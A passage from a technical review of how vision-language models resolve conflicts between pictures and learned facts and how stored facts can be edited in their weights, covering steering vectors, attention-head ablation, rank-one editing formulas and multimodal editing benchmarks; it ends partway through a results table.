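Missing facts still matter for some models and questions. Vo and colleagues found that, on 36.8% to 37.7% of all PopVQA questions, the models recognised the entity but still answered wrongly when given its name. These models were older and did not reason at length, and many of the questions may have asked for facts they had never learned.

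Min and colleagues also studied what helps a reasoning model identify the subject. They took questions that a model sometimes answered correctly, chose an attempt that ended with the wrong entity, and inserted a sentence into the reasoning just before the first wrong name. A distinctive detail, such as the keys associated with Saint Peter, raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1 points. After the model had proposed a wrong name, the distinctive detail still added 7.2 points, but the description did not improve accuracy.

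The researchers kept only details that let another language model name the entity without seeing the picture. The inserted sentence therefore turned part of the visual task into a text question, much as writing the entity's name does. For example, a model that reads about two keys beside a seated man can use what it learned from text about Saint Peter. The experiment shows that the right written clue can help the model recall a name it already knows, but without the inserted sentence, the model would have to notice that clue in the picture on its own.

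## What happens when the picture contradicts what the model has learned?

When a user shows a model a picture of an ordinary strawberry and asks what colour it is, the picture and what the model learned in training both support "red", so the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. If the strawberry in the picture is blue, an answer of "blue" shows that the model relied on the picture, while "red" shows that it relied on what it had learned.

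When a picture contradicts what the model has learned, the conflict is between an input and parametric knowledge, which is stored in the model's weights. Two inputs can also conflict, as when a photograph shows a cat and the accompanying text describes a dog. The model doesn't need a stored fact to choose between them because both answers are in the prompt, so a finding about one kind of conflict may not apply to the other.

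In most tests of the first kind, the question also names the object, so the model can recall "red" from the word "strawberry" and avoid the difficulty of recalling a fact from a picture alone.

### Making a blue strawberry

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built a dataset called Visual CounterFact from objects with a typical colour. They started with a survey in which people listed the attributes of everyday objects, and kept an object if at least 30% of participants mentioned the same colour. GPT-4o suggested typical colours for further objects. The researchers then made each picture in three steps:

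1. They downloaded photographs of the object on a white background and kept the one that GPT-4o scored highest for colour and realism.
2. They asked LLaVA-NeXT for the object's colour and picked a replacement from the five colours it considered least likely, leaving out any that looked too similar to the original.
3. They used a segmentation model to isolate the object and changed only its hue, which preserved the texture and shading.

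There are 575 recoloured pictures and another 877 that reverse the sizes of two objects, so that a fly, for example, looks bigger than a strawberry. The size-reversed pictures are harder to interpret because a large picture of a fly doesn't really contradict the fact that flies are small.

The test also works only if the model has learned the usual answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three models "What color are most strawberries?" and similar questions alongside ordinary photographs, and the models were right 84% to 87% of the time. This is weak evidence that they had learned the usual answers, because the right colour was visible in the picture.

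Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, removed the picture instead. They took an existing collection of 500 absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had GPT-4o write an unfinished sentence for each. They dropped sentences for which the model already favoured the odd answer without the picture, which left over 430 examples per model. Given only "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%, and Gemma-3-12B gave it almost 100%. With the picture, the probability of "moon" fell to 17% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 0.02% in Gemma-3-12B, and "sun" became more likely in both.

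In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) asked the model two questions about each recoloured picture. They kept a picture of a blue strawberry only if the model answered "blue" when asked what colour the strawberry is "here" and "red" when asked what colour a strawberry is "usually". The answer "red" can't have come from the picture, but this rule also excludes every case in which the picture misled the model about what is usual.

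### How often the picture wins

Golovanevsky and colleagues showed pictures of recoloured objects to LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters. When asked about the colour of "this" object, the models reported the altered colour 82% to 84% of the time. When asked about "most" objects of the same kind, they were right only 38% to 47% of the time, and often gave the colour in the picture instead.

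Ortu and colleagues found that the picture prevailed in about three-quarters of their examples. This may not be a mistake, because "The wolf is howling at the" could be an unfinished caption, and "sun" would then be the right completion.

Golovanevsky and colleagues also tried to control which source the model used. They calculated a steering vector, which is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour:

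s(ℓ) = average over examples of (h_this(ℓ) − h_most(ℓ))

Here h_this and h_most are the vectors at the last position in layer ℓ when the model processes the same recoloured picture with each question. Adding s in a few neighbouring layers pushes the answer towards the picture, and subtracting it pushes the answer towards the learned fact. The most effective ranges all lay between layers 10 and 24.

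Steering towards the picture changed an average of 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers. Steering towards what the model had learned changed only 53.4% and 41.7% on average. The researchers calculated the vectors from the dataset and reported the ranges of layers that worked best, so the success rates could be lower for new objects.

The vector may work partly by changing how the model interprets the question, since it is the difference between asking about "this" object and "most" objects. But in LLaVA-NeXT, the vector increased attention to the picture by up to 40% on the colour task, compared with 13% for replacing "most" with "this" in the question.

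### Attention heads that support the learned answer

A steering vector changes the whole residual stream at one position, so it doesn't show which components are responsible. To find these components, Lietzow and colleagues tested five models from three families on 467 recoloured pictures from Visual CounterFact. They ran each model twice on each picture, once with the "usually" question and once with the "here" question, then copied the output of one attention head or MLP layer at the last position from one run into the other.

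They scored each copy as follows:

score = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target)

D is the logit of the usual colour minus the logit of the altered one. Suppose D is 3 in the "usually" run and −5 in the "here" run. If copying one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run lowers D to 1, the score is (1 − 3) / (−5 − 3), or 0.25, which means that head alone accounts for a quarter of the difference between the two runs.

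Most heads scored close to zero. The researchers called a head "promoting" if it stood out for moving the answer towards the source run in both directions of copying. To test whether the model needed the promoting heads, the researchers set all of those heads' outputs to zero at the last position.

| Model | Accuracy on "usually", ordinary picture | Accuracy on "usually", recoloured picture | Heads removed | "Usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed |
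|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 95.1% | 17.7% | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.7% | 55.7% | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.7% | 21.7% | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 91.7% | 32.4% | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 93.0% | 44.6% | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

The last two columns cover only the examples that passed the researchers' filter, between 73 and 212 per model. Without the promoting heads, the models mostly answered "blue" to both questions. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models follow the picture by default and need a small set of heads to override it with a learned fact.

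The heads removed in this test made up only 1.6% to 3.8% of all heads. The reported size of the full set, 2.5% to 4.8%, also includes "suppressing" heads, which were left in place. The effect was concentrated in individual heads in some models and spread across heads in others. Removing one head changed 58.7% of the "usually" answers in the smaller PaliGemma 2, but removing any one head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed at most 9.4%.

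Most of these heads don't seem to supply the colour themselves. When the researchers converted head outputs into words, only a few late heads regularly had the altered colour among their top 20 words. The researchers call these writing heads and the earlier ones routing heads, because the earlier ones appear to control what information reaches the answer. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the share of attention that the selected heads gave the picture fell by an average of 19 to 24 percentage points when the question included "usually". In PaliGemma 2, the heads' attention barely changed, so they must have received different information from the same positions.

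Removing MLP layers had a weaker and less consistent effect, changing between 11% and 74% of the "usually" answers. Lietzow and colleagues suggest that MLP layers strengthen the learned answer after the heads have selected it. However, they intervened only at the last position. The model may already have retrieved "red" at the word "strawberry", just as text models retrieve facts about a subject at its name.

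### Is the picture really the default?

Lietzow and colleagues found the heads by changing the question but not the picture, so the heads may process the word "usually" rather than choose between the picture and what the model has learned. If removing them stops "usually" from affecting the answer, the model may treat both questions as being about the strawberry in the picture. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest varying both the question and the picture in one experiment.

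The researchers also selected heads by changing the picture and keeping the question the same. Removing those heads changed at most 40.6% of the "here" answers, which they consider consistent with their conclusion because it is well below 68%. But the results for individual models are less favourable. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the 40.6% occurred, only 1.4% of the "usually" answers changed. LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the same reversal, while the two PaliGemma 2 models did not. So in three of the five models, which answer was easier to disrupt depended on how the researchers chose the heads.

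The "usually" answers may also have had smaller margins to begin with. The models got many of these questions wrong, so even when they answered correctly, "red" may have scored only slightly higher than "blue". Comparing examples with equal margins would help rule this out.

The heads appear to matter for more than colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search on 42 absurd scenes, including a snowplow clearing sand, for which the competing answers are "snow" and "sand", and again found 66 of the original 74 promoting heads. Removing the heads selected on these scenes changed 38% to 59% of the "usually" answers and 4% to 14% of the "here" answers. However, only 17 to 33 scenes per model produced different answers to the two questions, and the difference between the "usually" and "here" rates was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

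### Which answer appears first?

Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the two colours through the layers. When they asked LLaVA-NeXT about "most" objects, the usual colour became more likely in the middle-to-late layers, then the altered colour overtook it near the end. They conclude that the models rely on learned knowledge first and on the picture later.

Lietzow and colleagues report the opposite order. They copied the whole residual-stream vector at the last position from one run into the other. In LLaVA-NeXT, vectors from the "here" run changed half of the "usually" answers by layer 12, but vectors from the "usually" run didn't change half of the "here" answers until layer 31. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the corresponding layers were 18 and 21.

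These results may be compatible. The learned answer could appear first in the logit lens and still be weak enough for a copied vector to change it in early layers. The examples also differ, because Lietzow and colleagues kept only those in which the "usually" question led to the learned answer.

Models also switch from the learned answer to the visible one less often than the general conclusion suggests. The leading answer changed at least once in 58% of LLaVA-NeXT's colour examples, but only 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's. Neither study shows that the two answers take the lead in the same order in all models.

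Studies also differ on which components support the learned answer. Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to attention and MLP outputs at the last position in LLaVA-NeXT. From about layer 15, attention outputs tended to favour the word that matched the picture, while MLP outputs, especially in the final layers, tended to favour the learned word. This seems to contradict the finding that learned answers depend on attention heads.

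The likely explanation is that Ortu and colleagues measured what a component adds directly to the answer, while removing a head also changes what later layers do with its output. A routing head could help the model answer "red" without adding "red" directly to the answer.

Ortu and colleagues also found that the 20 heads that most favoured the visible answer gave about 60% of their attention to the picture, compared with under 30% for the 20 that most favoured the learned answer. They could steer the model towards its learned knowledge by reducing the first group's attention to the picture and increasing the second group's attention to the text.

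### When a picture and a text disagree

In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied conflict between two inputs. They gave models a picture and a text that supported different answers, followed by an instruction such as "You should follow the textual context rather than the visual content." Their 2,000 examples test whether the model uses the input it is told to use.

The researchers used attention knockout to find out where this choice takes place, blocking links in three neighbouring layers at a time. They measured how each block changed the balance between the two answers:

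effect = sign(p̃ − p) × KL(P ‖ P̃)

Here p and p̃ are the instructed answer's share of the probability before and after the block, and P and P̃ are the full distributions over the competing answers. If the instructed answer falls from 90% to 60% and the other rises from 10% to 40%, the KL divergence is about 0.23. The effect is −0.23, with a minus sign because the block made the instructed answer less likely.

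In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, blocking the direct link from either input to the answer had little effect, while blocking the link from the inputs to the instruction had a much larger one. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues had found a similar route in LLaVA, from the picture through the question to the answer.

The instruction comes just before the answer, so its position might explain this result. To check, Zhang, Xu and colleagues separated the words specifying which input to follow from those specifying the format, such as "Answer the question with a single word." Blocking links to the first group did far more damage, even when the two groups were swapped. The meaning of the words therefore matters as well as their position.

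The logit lens suggested that the model makes its choice at the instruction's tokens. In early layers, those tokens favoured the instructed answer in only about half of the examples, the rate expected by chance. In deeper layers, the figure rose above 95%. The researchers conclude that early attention layers collect information from both inputs and deeper ones strengthen the instructed answer. MLP layers had no consistent effect.

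In a captioning test with a misleading text beside the picture, the researchers blocked the link from the picture to the instruction in layers 14 to 16 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The caption's METEOR score, which measures how closely it matches human captions, fell from 20.0 to 2.3. When they instead blocked the direct link from the picture to the generated words in those layers, the score stayed at 20.0. The large drop suggests that the instruction's tokens pass on much of the visual content as well as the choice between the picture and the text.

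### Changing a few heads

Zhang, Xu and colleagues ranked the attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by how much they shifted the instruction's tokens towards the instructed answer. Using only examples the model had answered as instructed, they then set the outputs of the top 40 heads, about 5% of the total, to zero at the instruction's tokens. The share of answers that followed an instruction to use the text fell by around 60 percentage points, while zeroing 40 random heads had little effect.

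The paper states that removing 5% of the heads preserves the model's general abilities, but it gives test results for those abilities only up to 30 heads, or just under 4%. With 30 heads removed, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 63.3% on questions about text in pictures and fell from 68.3% to 66.9% on a broad knowledge test.

Multiplying the outputs of 30 selected heads by a constant corrected up to about 60% of the examples in which the model had used the wrong input. Because this test included only failures, it doesn't show how many correct answers the same change would spoil. With a constant of 18, the model followed almost none of the instructions.

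Following the text and following the picture depended on largely different attention heads. Only five heads ranked in the top 40 for both, and removing just those five had almost no effect.

### When sound and video disagree

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, replaced the soundtracks of 250 videos with sounds that didn't match the scene. Working mainly with Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, they compared captions for these videos with captions for 250 unaltered ones. Another language model scored how well each caption matched human descriptions of the sound. The average score was 60% for the unaltered videos and 23% for the altered ones. One altered video had the sound of a crying baby and a child speaking, but the model described the "clear and distinct" sound of a helicopter visible on screen.

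The model had more information about the sound than its captions suggested. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the audio tokens, the decoded words covered 61.4% of the sounds in the human descriptions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the caption score, which also penalises invented sounds.

Attention knockout provided better evidence that the video was interfering. The researchers asked the model to describe what it heard and stopped the generated words from attending to the video in nine neighbouring layers. On altered videos, blocking this attention in the final layers improved the descriptions of sound by about 50% in relative terms. Blocking attention to the audio made them up to about 50% worse, so the model used the soundtrack to some extent. The video had a similar effect in VideoLLaMA 2.1 and a weaker one in MiniCPM-o 2.6.

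The researchers suggest that the audio-visual model inherited this bias from training on pictures. They gave Qwen2.5-VL, which receives no sound, the same video and the words that the audio-visual model had already written. For words describing sounds, the audio-visual model's choice was among Qwen2.5-VL's top three in 85% of cases. However, the earlier words alone make some of these choices easy to predict, and unaltered videos often show what is making the sound. Comparing the models on only the first word that names each sound, and only in the altered videos, would test the explanation more directly.

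This conflict between the soundtrack and the video also involves parametric knowledge. The model can invent the sound of a helicopter only because it has learned that helicopters make noise.

### Findings that apply to both kinds of conflict

In both kinds of conflict, changing a small share of attention heads can change which source the answer agrees with, and so can rewording the prompt. Models can also give the wrong answer even when they have the information needed for the right one, such as a strawberry's usual colour or the sound of a crying baby.

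The advantage of visual information is less general. Pictures often overrode learned facts, and video often overrode sound, but *Instruction Anchor* tested whether models follow instructions, not whether they rely more on pictures than on text when the prompt doesn't specify which to use. MLP layers' tendency to support learned answers also applies only to conflicts between a picture and a learned fact, because choosing between two supplied answers doesn't require a stored fact.

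It is unclear whether the same heads handle both kinds of conflict. Both studies used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Lietzow and colleagues changed heads at the last position, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues changed them at the instruction's tokens. Removing each set of heads and testing the model on the other kind of conflict would show how far the two sets overlap.

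## Can a stored fact be changed by editing the weights?

Model editing changes the weights, so its effect lasts, whereas adding steering vectors or disabling attention heads affects a model only while the intervention is in place. Basu and colleagues built an editing method called MultEdit to test the layers that their causal traces had identified. If MLP layers 1 to 4 hold the facts that LLaVA uses to answer questions about pictures, rewriting one of those layers should change the answer.

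### One edit, step by step

MultEdit changes only the second matrix of one MLP layer, which it treats as an associative memory of keys and values. Suppose LLaVA sees the Space Needle and answers "Portland" when the user asks, "Which city is this building located in?" The correction takes three steps:

1. The researchers run the model on the photograph and the question. They save the key k, which is the matrix's input at the last token of the visual constraint ("building").
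2. They replace the matrix's output at that token with an adjustable vector z. They leave the weights alone and change z by gradient descent until the model gives "Seattle" a high probability.
3. They solve for a new matrix W that turns k into z but stays close to the old matrix W′.

The third step minimises this quantity:

‖Wk − z‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

The first term is small when the new matrix produces the desired value, and the second is small when the matrix has changed little. λ sets the balance between them. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

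(Wk − z)kᵀ + λ(W − W′) = 0

Moving the terms that contain W to one side gives W(λI + kkᵀ) = λW′ + zkᵀ, so the new matrix is:

W* = (λW′ + zkᵀ)(λI + kkᵀ)⁻¹

A second form makes the effect easier to see. If D is the change to the matrix, so that W* = W′ + D, the zero-derivative condition becomes:

λD = (z − W′k − Dk)kᵀ

The right-hand side is a column vector times the row vector kᵀ, so D must also have the form ukᵀ for some vector u. Substituting this gives u = (z − W′k) / (λ + k·k), and therefore:

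W* = W′ + (z − W′k)kᵀ / (λ + k·k)

The vector z − W′k is the gap between the old output and the target. The change to the weights is called rank-one because it is one column times one row. It needs no further training, and an ordinary processor can compute it.

### What happens to other keys

The same matrix processes every other key too. For any key q, the output moves by the gap multiplied by (k·q) / (λ + k·k). Basu and colleagues used λ = 0.01. If k has length 1, then k·k = 1, and the shift depends on q as follows:

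| Dot product of q with the edited key | Share of the gap that q's output moves |
|---|---|
| 1 (the edited key itself) | 99.0% |
| 0.9 | 89.1% |
| 0.5 | 49.5% |
| 0 | 0% |

The edited key moves almost all the way to its target, and a key with a dot product of 0.5 moves half as far. Raising λ doesn't make the edit more selective, because it reduces both movements by the same proportion. With λ = 1, the edited key would move 50% of the way and the other key 25%.

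Two earlier methods for text models, ROME and MEMIT, handle this differently. As Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *MuEdit*, both methods collect a set of keys K₀ whose outputs should stay the same, and they penalise changes to those outputs. ROME requires the edited key to reach its target exactly, while MEMIT allows a small error. For a single edit, the MEMIT objective leads to this update:

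W* = W′ + (z − W′k)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + k·C⁻¹k), where C = K₀K₀ᵀ

MultEdit's formula is the special case in which C is the identity matrix, so it protects all directions equally.

In a two-dimensional example, the edited key is (0.5, 0.866) and another key is (1, 0), so their dot product is 0.5. Most of the protected keys lie along the first direction, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edited key still moves 98.7% of the way, but the other key now moves only 7%. AlphaEdit, a later method that Liang and colleagues build on, removes from the edit every direction that the protected keys use, so their outputs do not change.

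### Results on wrong answers and rare landmarks

Basu and colleagues tested MultEdit on about 450 questions from Multimodal Known that LLaVA had answered incorrectly. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82. On paraphrased questions it was 0.76, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. They also inserted facts about rare landmarks from Encyclopedic VQA, a dataset of detailed questions about pictures, such as "In which country is this island located?" After these edits, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.83, or 0.79 on paraphrases, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4%. On the questions LLaVA had answered incorrectly, MultEdit did better by every measure than fine-tuning, with or without a limit on how far the weights could move. Among layers 0 to 5, layer 2 gave the best results.

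The 0.82 figure mainly confirms that the method works as designed, because the researchers chose z to raise this same probability. The paraphrases are a better test, but they use the same photograph, so they don't show whether the correction holds for a different photograph of the same landmark.

The test on unrelated questions may also have missed the most likely kind of damage, a wrong answer when the edited question is asked about a different picture. The test used OK-VQA and the questions about film directors but not Multimodal Known, where different photographs share wordings such as "This building is located in which city?" Using probes, Venhoff and colleagues found little usable information about a picture's subject at the question's tokens in LLaVA's early layers. If that also applies to the key at "building" in layer 2, photographs of two different towers could produce nearly the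 same key. An edit for the Space Needle would then make LLaVA answer "Seattle" for the other tower as well. Repeating each edited question with photographs of other buildings would test this.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

It's natural to take a successful edit as confirmation of the trace, since the researchers changed a layer that tracing had picked out and the answer changed. Hase and colleagues tested that reasoning on the facts they had traced in GPT-J, using ROME to replace each one with a false fact at nine different layers. For example, an edit might make the model complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden" instead of "Spain". They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

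rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. If p rises from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88 / 0.98, or about 90%.

Facts with a stronger trace at a layer of GPT-J were generally no easier to rewrite there, although they should be if editing works best where a fact is stored. The correlation between trace strength and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The next table gives the share of the variation in rewrite scores that each predictor explained.

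| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the researchers edited | 94.7% |
| Strength of the trace at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The trace explained only another 0.1 percentage points of the variation in ROME's scores. There may have been little left to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably came from the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the researchers got similar results when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when they used another dataset or GPT-2 XL.

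The researchers also tested four other goals, including erasing the true fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods. The choice of edited layer explained 58.5% of the variation in these tests on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but the traces added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the researchers fine-tuned the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject's name. Causal tracing uses the same kind of noisy input, so even this small link may reflect the shared input rather than where the fact is stored.

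Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another. This is plausible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layer 2 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle", and researchers edit layer 5 so that it adds 6 to the score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", even though layer 2 still adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". The edit shows that layer 5 can control the answer, but it doesn't show that layer 5 stored the original fact.

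MultEdit's own results fit this account. When Basu and colleagues edited middle and late layers, which they had not identified through tracing, the edits still worked to some extent, though less well than in early layers. They note that this is similar to what Hase and colleagues found.

Editing early layers could work better for a simpler reason than where the fact is stored. MultEdit uses the key at the visual constraint, and the strongest attention contributions from that token to the last position were in layers 16 and 17. An edit in layer 25 would change the constraint's vector after most of this transfer had happened. Editing late layers at that token would therefore work poorly, wherever the model had stored the fact.

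### The case for localisation

Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is useless. Traces of text models pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. In experiments, editing MLP weights has also worked better than editing attention weights, although both can show strong effects in traces. Localisation may therefore help researchers choose which token and type of component to edit, even if it doesn't help them choose a layer for a particular fact.

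The best reply is that changing one answer is too easy a test. An edit can override the old answer to one question without changing what the model uses to answer related ones. If researchers changed the weights that the model normally uses to recall the Space Needle's city, its answers to questions that depend on the city, such as which state the tower is in, should change too. On this view, localisation should matter more for how far an edit spreads than for whether it changes the original answer. Testing this requires asking related questions as well as the edited one.

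### Benchmarks for multimodal editing

The first benchmark for editing multimodal models, MMEdit, came from Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* It has 2,093 test questions about pictures and 1,000 test captions, drawn from examples on which the multimodal model BLIP-2 did badly. The benchmark uses three kinds of measure:

- **Reliability** is the share of edits after which the model gives the desired answer.
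- **Generality** is the share of cases in which the new answer survives a rewording of the question or a change to the picture. Cheng and colleagues made the new pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator.
- **Locality** is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same, measured separately for text-only questions and questions about pictures. A wrong answer that stays wrong counts as a success.

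The table gives results for BLIP-2 on the picture questions, in percentages.

| Method | Reliability | Text generality | Text locality | Picture locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 57.7 | 46.7 | 21.7 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning the vision block | 60.6 | 49.8 | 100.0 | 8.5 |
| IKE | 99.7 | 91.6 | 48.8 | 2.5 |
| SERAC | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 2.9 |
| MEND | 98.5 | 97.5 | 99.9 | 96.7 |

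IKE and SERAC do not change the original weights. IKE puts the new fact and similar examples in the prompt. SERAC stores edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to decide when a second model should answer. MEND does change the weights, by training a small network that converts an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted weight change.

SERAC shows why locality needs separate scores for text and pictures. It was almost perfect on the first three measures, but it changed the answers to about 97% of unrelated questions about pictures. Scores also depend on how researchers count correct answers. After Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of another model, MiniGPT-4, 70.1% of its answer tokens were correct, but only 0.1% of its complete answers matched exactly.

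MEND also worked much better on BLIP-2's language module than on its vision module, with 99.4% of answer tokens correct compared with 65.2%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that facts about different modalities may be stored in separate parameters. A simpler reason they give is that the last language layer acts directly on the output, while the vision module changes only the language model's input. Many of the errors in MMEdit are failures of recognition, such as calling a barrier a ladder, so the difference is weak evidence of where a fact like the tower's city is stored.

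*MME-Survey* (2024) notes that MMEdit's generated pictures may not represent real use and that the benchmark doesn't test portability (whether an edit carries over to related questions). VLKEB, a later benchmark, uses real photographs and tests portability. Both were still standard benchmarks in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026).

Portability has remained difficult. In *MMKE-Bench* (2025), every method fell short on it, and most methods preserved answers to text questions better than answers about pictures. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that editing left most answers to portability questions unchanged, even when the edit itself had succeeded. It also found a trade-off between generality and locality. IKE had nearly perfect generality but severely damaged locality, while GRACE, another method,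 had nearly perfect locality but very little generality.

### Choosing layers for each fact

Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether localisation helps an edit spread in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their method, LDKE, chooses layers separately for each edit. It uses the logit lens at the last position to compare the probability of the desired answer just before and just after each MLP layer:

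c(ℓ) = log P after(ℓ) − log P before(ℓ)

If a layer raises the probability of "Seattle" from 2% to 5%, its score is log(0.05 / 0.02), or about 0.92. Scoring all the layers takes one run of the model, while causal tracing takes many. LDKE then edits the highest-scoring layers in the second half of the network, using a trained editor similar to MEND.

LDKE also has a classifier that compares each new question's vector with the edited question's vector. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.5, the model uses the edited weights, and otherwise it uses the original ones. The old fact therefore remains in the original weights. The classifier needs training because related and unrelated questions about the same picture initially have similar vectors. In BLIP-2, before training, the average similarity to the edited question was 0.75 for related questions and 0.68 for unrelated ones. After training,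 the averages were 0.70 and 0.30.

The researchers tested three models on FGVEdit, a benchmark that asks related and unrelated questions about the edited picture. The table gives LDKE's scores as percentages.

| Model | Reliability | Generality | Text locality | Related questions correct | Unrelated answers unchanged, same picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-OPT | 97.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 61.1 | 86.2 |
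| Gemma3-4B | 95.2 | 93.6 | 100.0 | 53.2 | 65.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 96.0 | 91.1 | 100.0 | 73.3 | 23.5 |

In InternVL3.5, an edit left text-only answers intact but changed about three-quarters of the answers to unrelated questions about the same picture, a serious problem that the first three scores don't show. On VLKEB, LDKE had the highest portability of the seven methods tested, but only 45.2% in Gemma3 and 18.6% in InternVL3.5, even though its reliability was about 97% in both.

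To see whether the choice of layers mattered, Gu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them.

| Layers edited | Reliability | Related questions correct | Unrelated answers unchanged, same picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.8 | 70.9 | 19.8 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 95.2 | 75.0 | 17.4 |
| Chosen for each edit by LDKE | 96.0 | 76.3 | 19.7 |

This supports the best defence of localisation. Tracing made almost no difference to reliability but raised the score on related questions by about four points. But it also lowered the score on unrelated questions about the same picture, so part of the gain may come from a broader edit rather than a better-placed one. The traced layers were compared only with the last three layers, so any earlier layers might have done as well. The table's caption names Gemma3, but the first row exactly matches MEND's results for InternVL3.5 elsewhere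 in the paper, so the scores are probably for InternVL3.5.

LDKE's score measures support for the new answer, so it doesn't locate the old fact. It also considers only the second half of the network, whereas MultEdit worked best in layer 2. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026) also found that the largest module contributions shifted towards late layers in BLIP2-OPT, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. These methods use different tokens and change the weights differently, so the contrast doesn't prove that one set of layers is wrong. But if edits can succeed in either half of a network, a successful edit alone can't show where the model stores the fact.

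Repeated edits are harder than single ones. After 10 edits in a row, LDKE's reliability, generality and portability fell almost to zero. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the trained editor, which was trained to edit the original weights and becomes less suitable as those weights change. LiveEdit, a method designed for long sequences of edits, remained stable after 100 edits. Researchers now test even longer sequences. *ROSE* (2026), for example, measures LLaVA-1.5 after 1, 100 and 1,000 edits.

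### Edits that work only with the picture

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* that an edit made with a photograph often fails to hold when a user types the name. They adapted examples from MMKE-Bench into three forms. One names the subject without a picture, another shows the picture and refers to "the person in the photo", and the third gives both. They call it a decoupling failure when an edit works when the picture and name appear together but the old answer returns when they are given separately.

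To explain the failure, Fu and colleagues used Pan and colleagues' direct-contribution score to find the MLP neurons that contributed most to the answer in each form. In InstructBLIP, the top 1,000 neurons for text alone and for the picture without the name overlapped by only 0.022. In Qwen-VL, the overlap was about 0.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that models keep knowledge about an entity in separate pathways for text and pictures.

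Their editing method, DECODE, therefore changes two groups of neurons. It adds a learned vector to each selected neuron's value in the MLP's second matrix. It trains one group's vectors on questions with pictures and the other's on text-only questions, with a penalty for other changes in the output. The next table compares DECODE with fine-tuning, SERAC and FiNE, another method that edits individual neurons. In each cell, the first score is for text alone and the second is for picture and text together. Reliability and generality are percentages of exact matches. Locality is the average similarity between the outputs before and after editing, so it isn't comparable with the locality scores in MMEdit.

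| Model | Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Fine-tuning | 98.2 / 99.4 | 96.2 / 99.3 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| InstructBLIP | SERAC | 28.1 / 99.6 | 15.9 / 99.6 | 100.0 / 99.6 |
| InstructBLIP | FiNE | 68.3 / 86.5 | 58.3 / 82.3 | 40.1 / 48.8 |
| InstructBLIP | DECODE | 96.3 / 91.7 | 83.6 / 91.1 | 46.1 / 45.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Fine-tuning | 99.7 / 100.0 | 99.4 / 100.0 | 21.1 / 20.4 |
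| LLaVA-1.5 | SERAC | 26.6 / 99.6 | 14.0 / 99.6 | 100.0 / 99.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FiNE | 92.7 / 97.0 | 88.1 / 97.0 | 28.0 / 34.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | DECODE | 94.5 / 91.1 | 86.6 / 88.5 | 54.3 / 55.8 |
| Qwen-VL | Fine-tuning | 98.2 / 98.8 | 97.3 / 98.7 | 0.7 / 7.0 |
| Qwen-VL | SERAC | 27.8 / 99.8 | 16.1 / 99.8 | 96.2 / 97.9 |
| Qwen-VL | FiNE | 79.8 / 92.3 | 66.9 / 90.4 | 18.8 / 18.2 |
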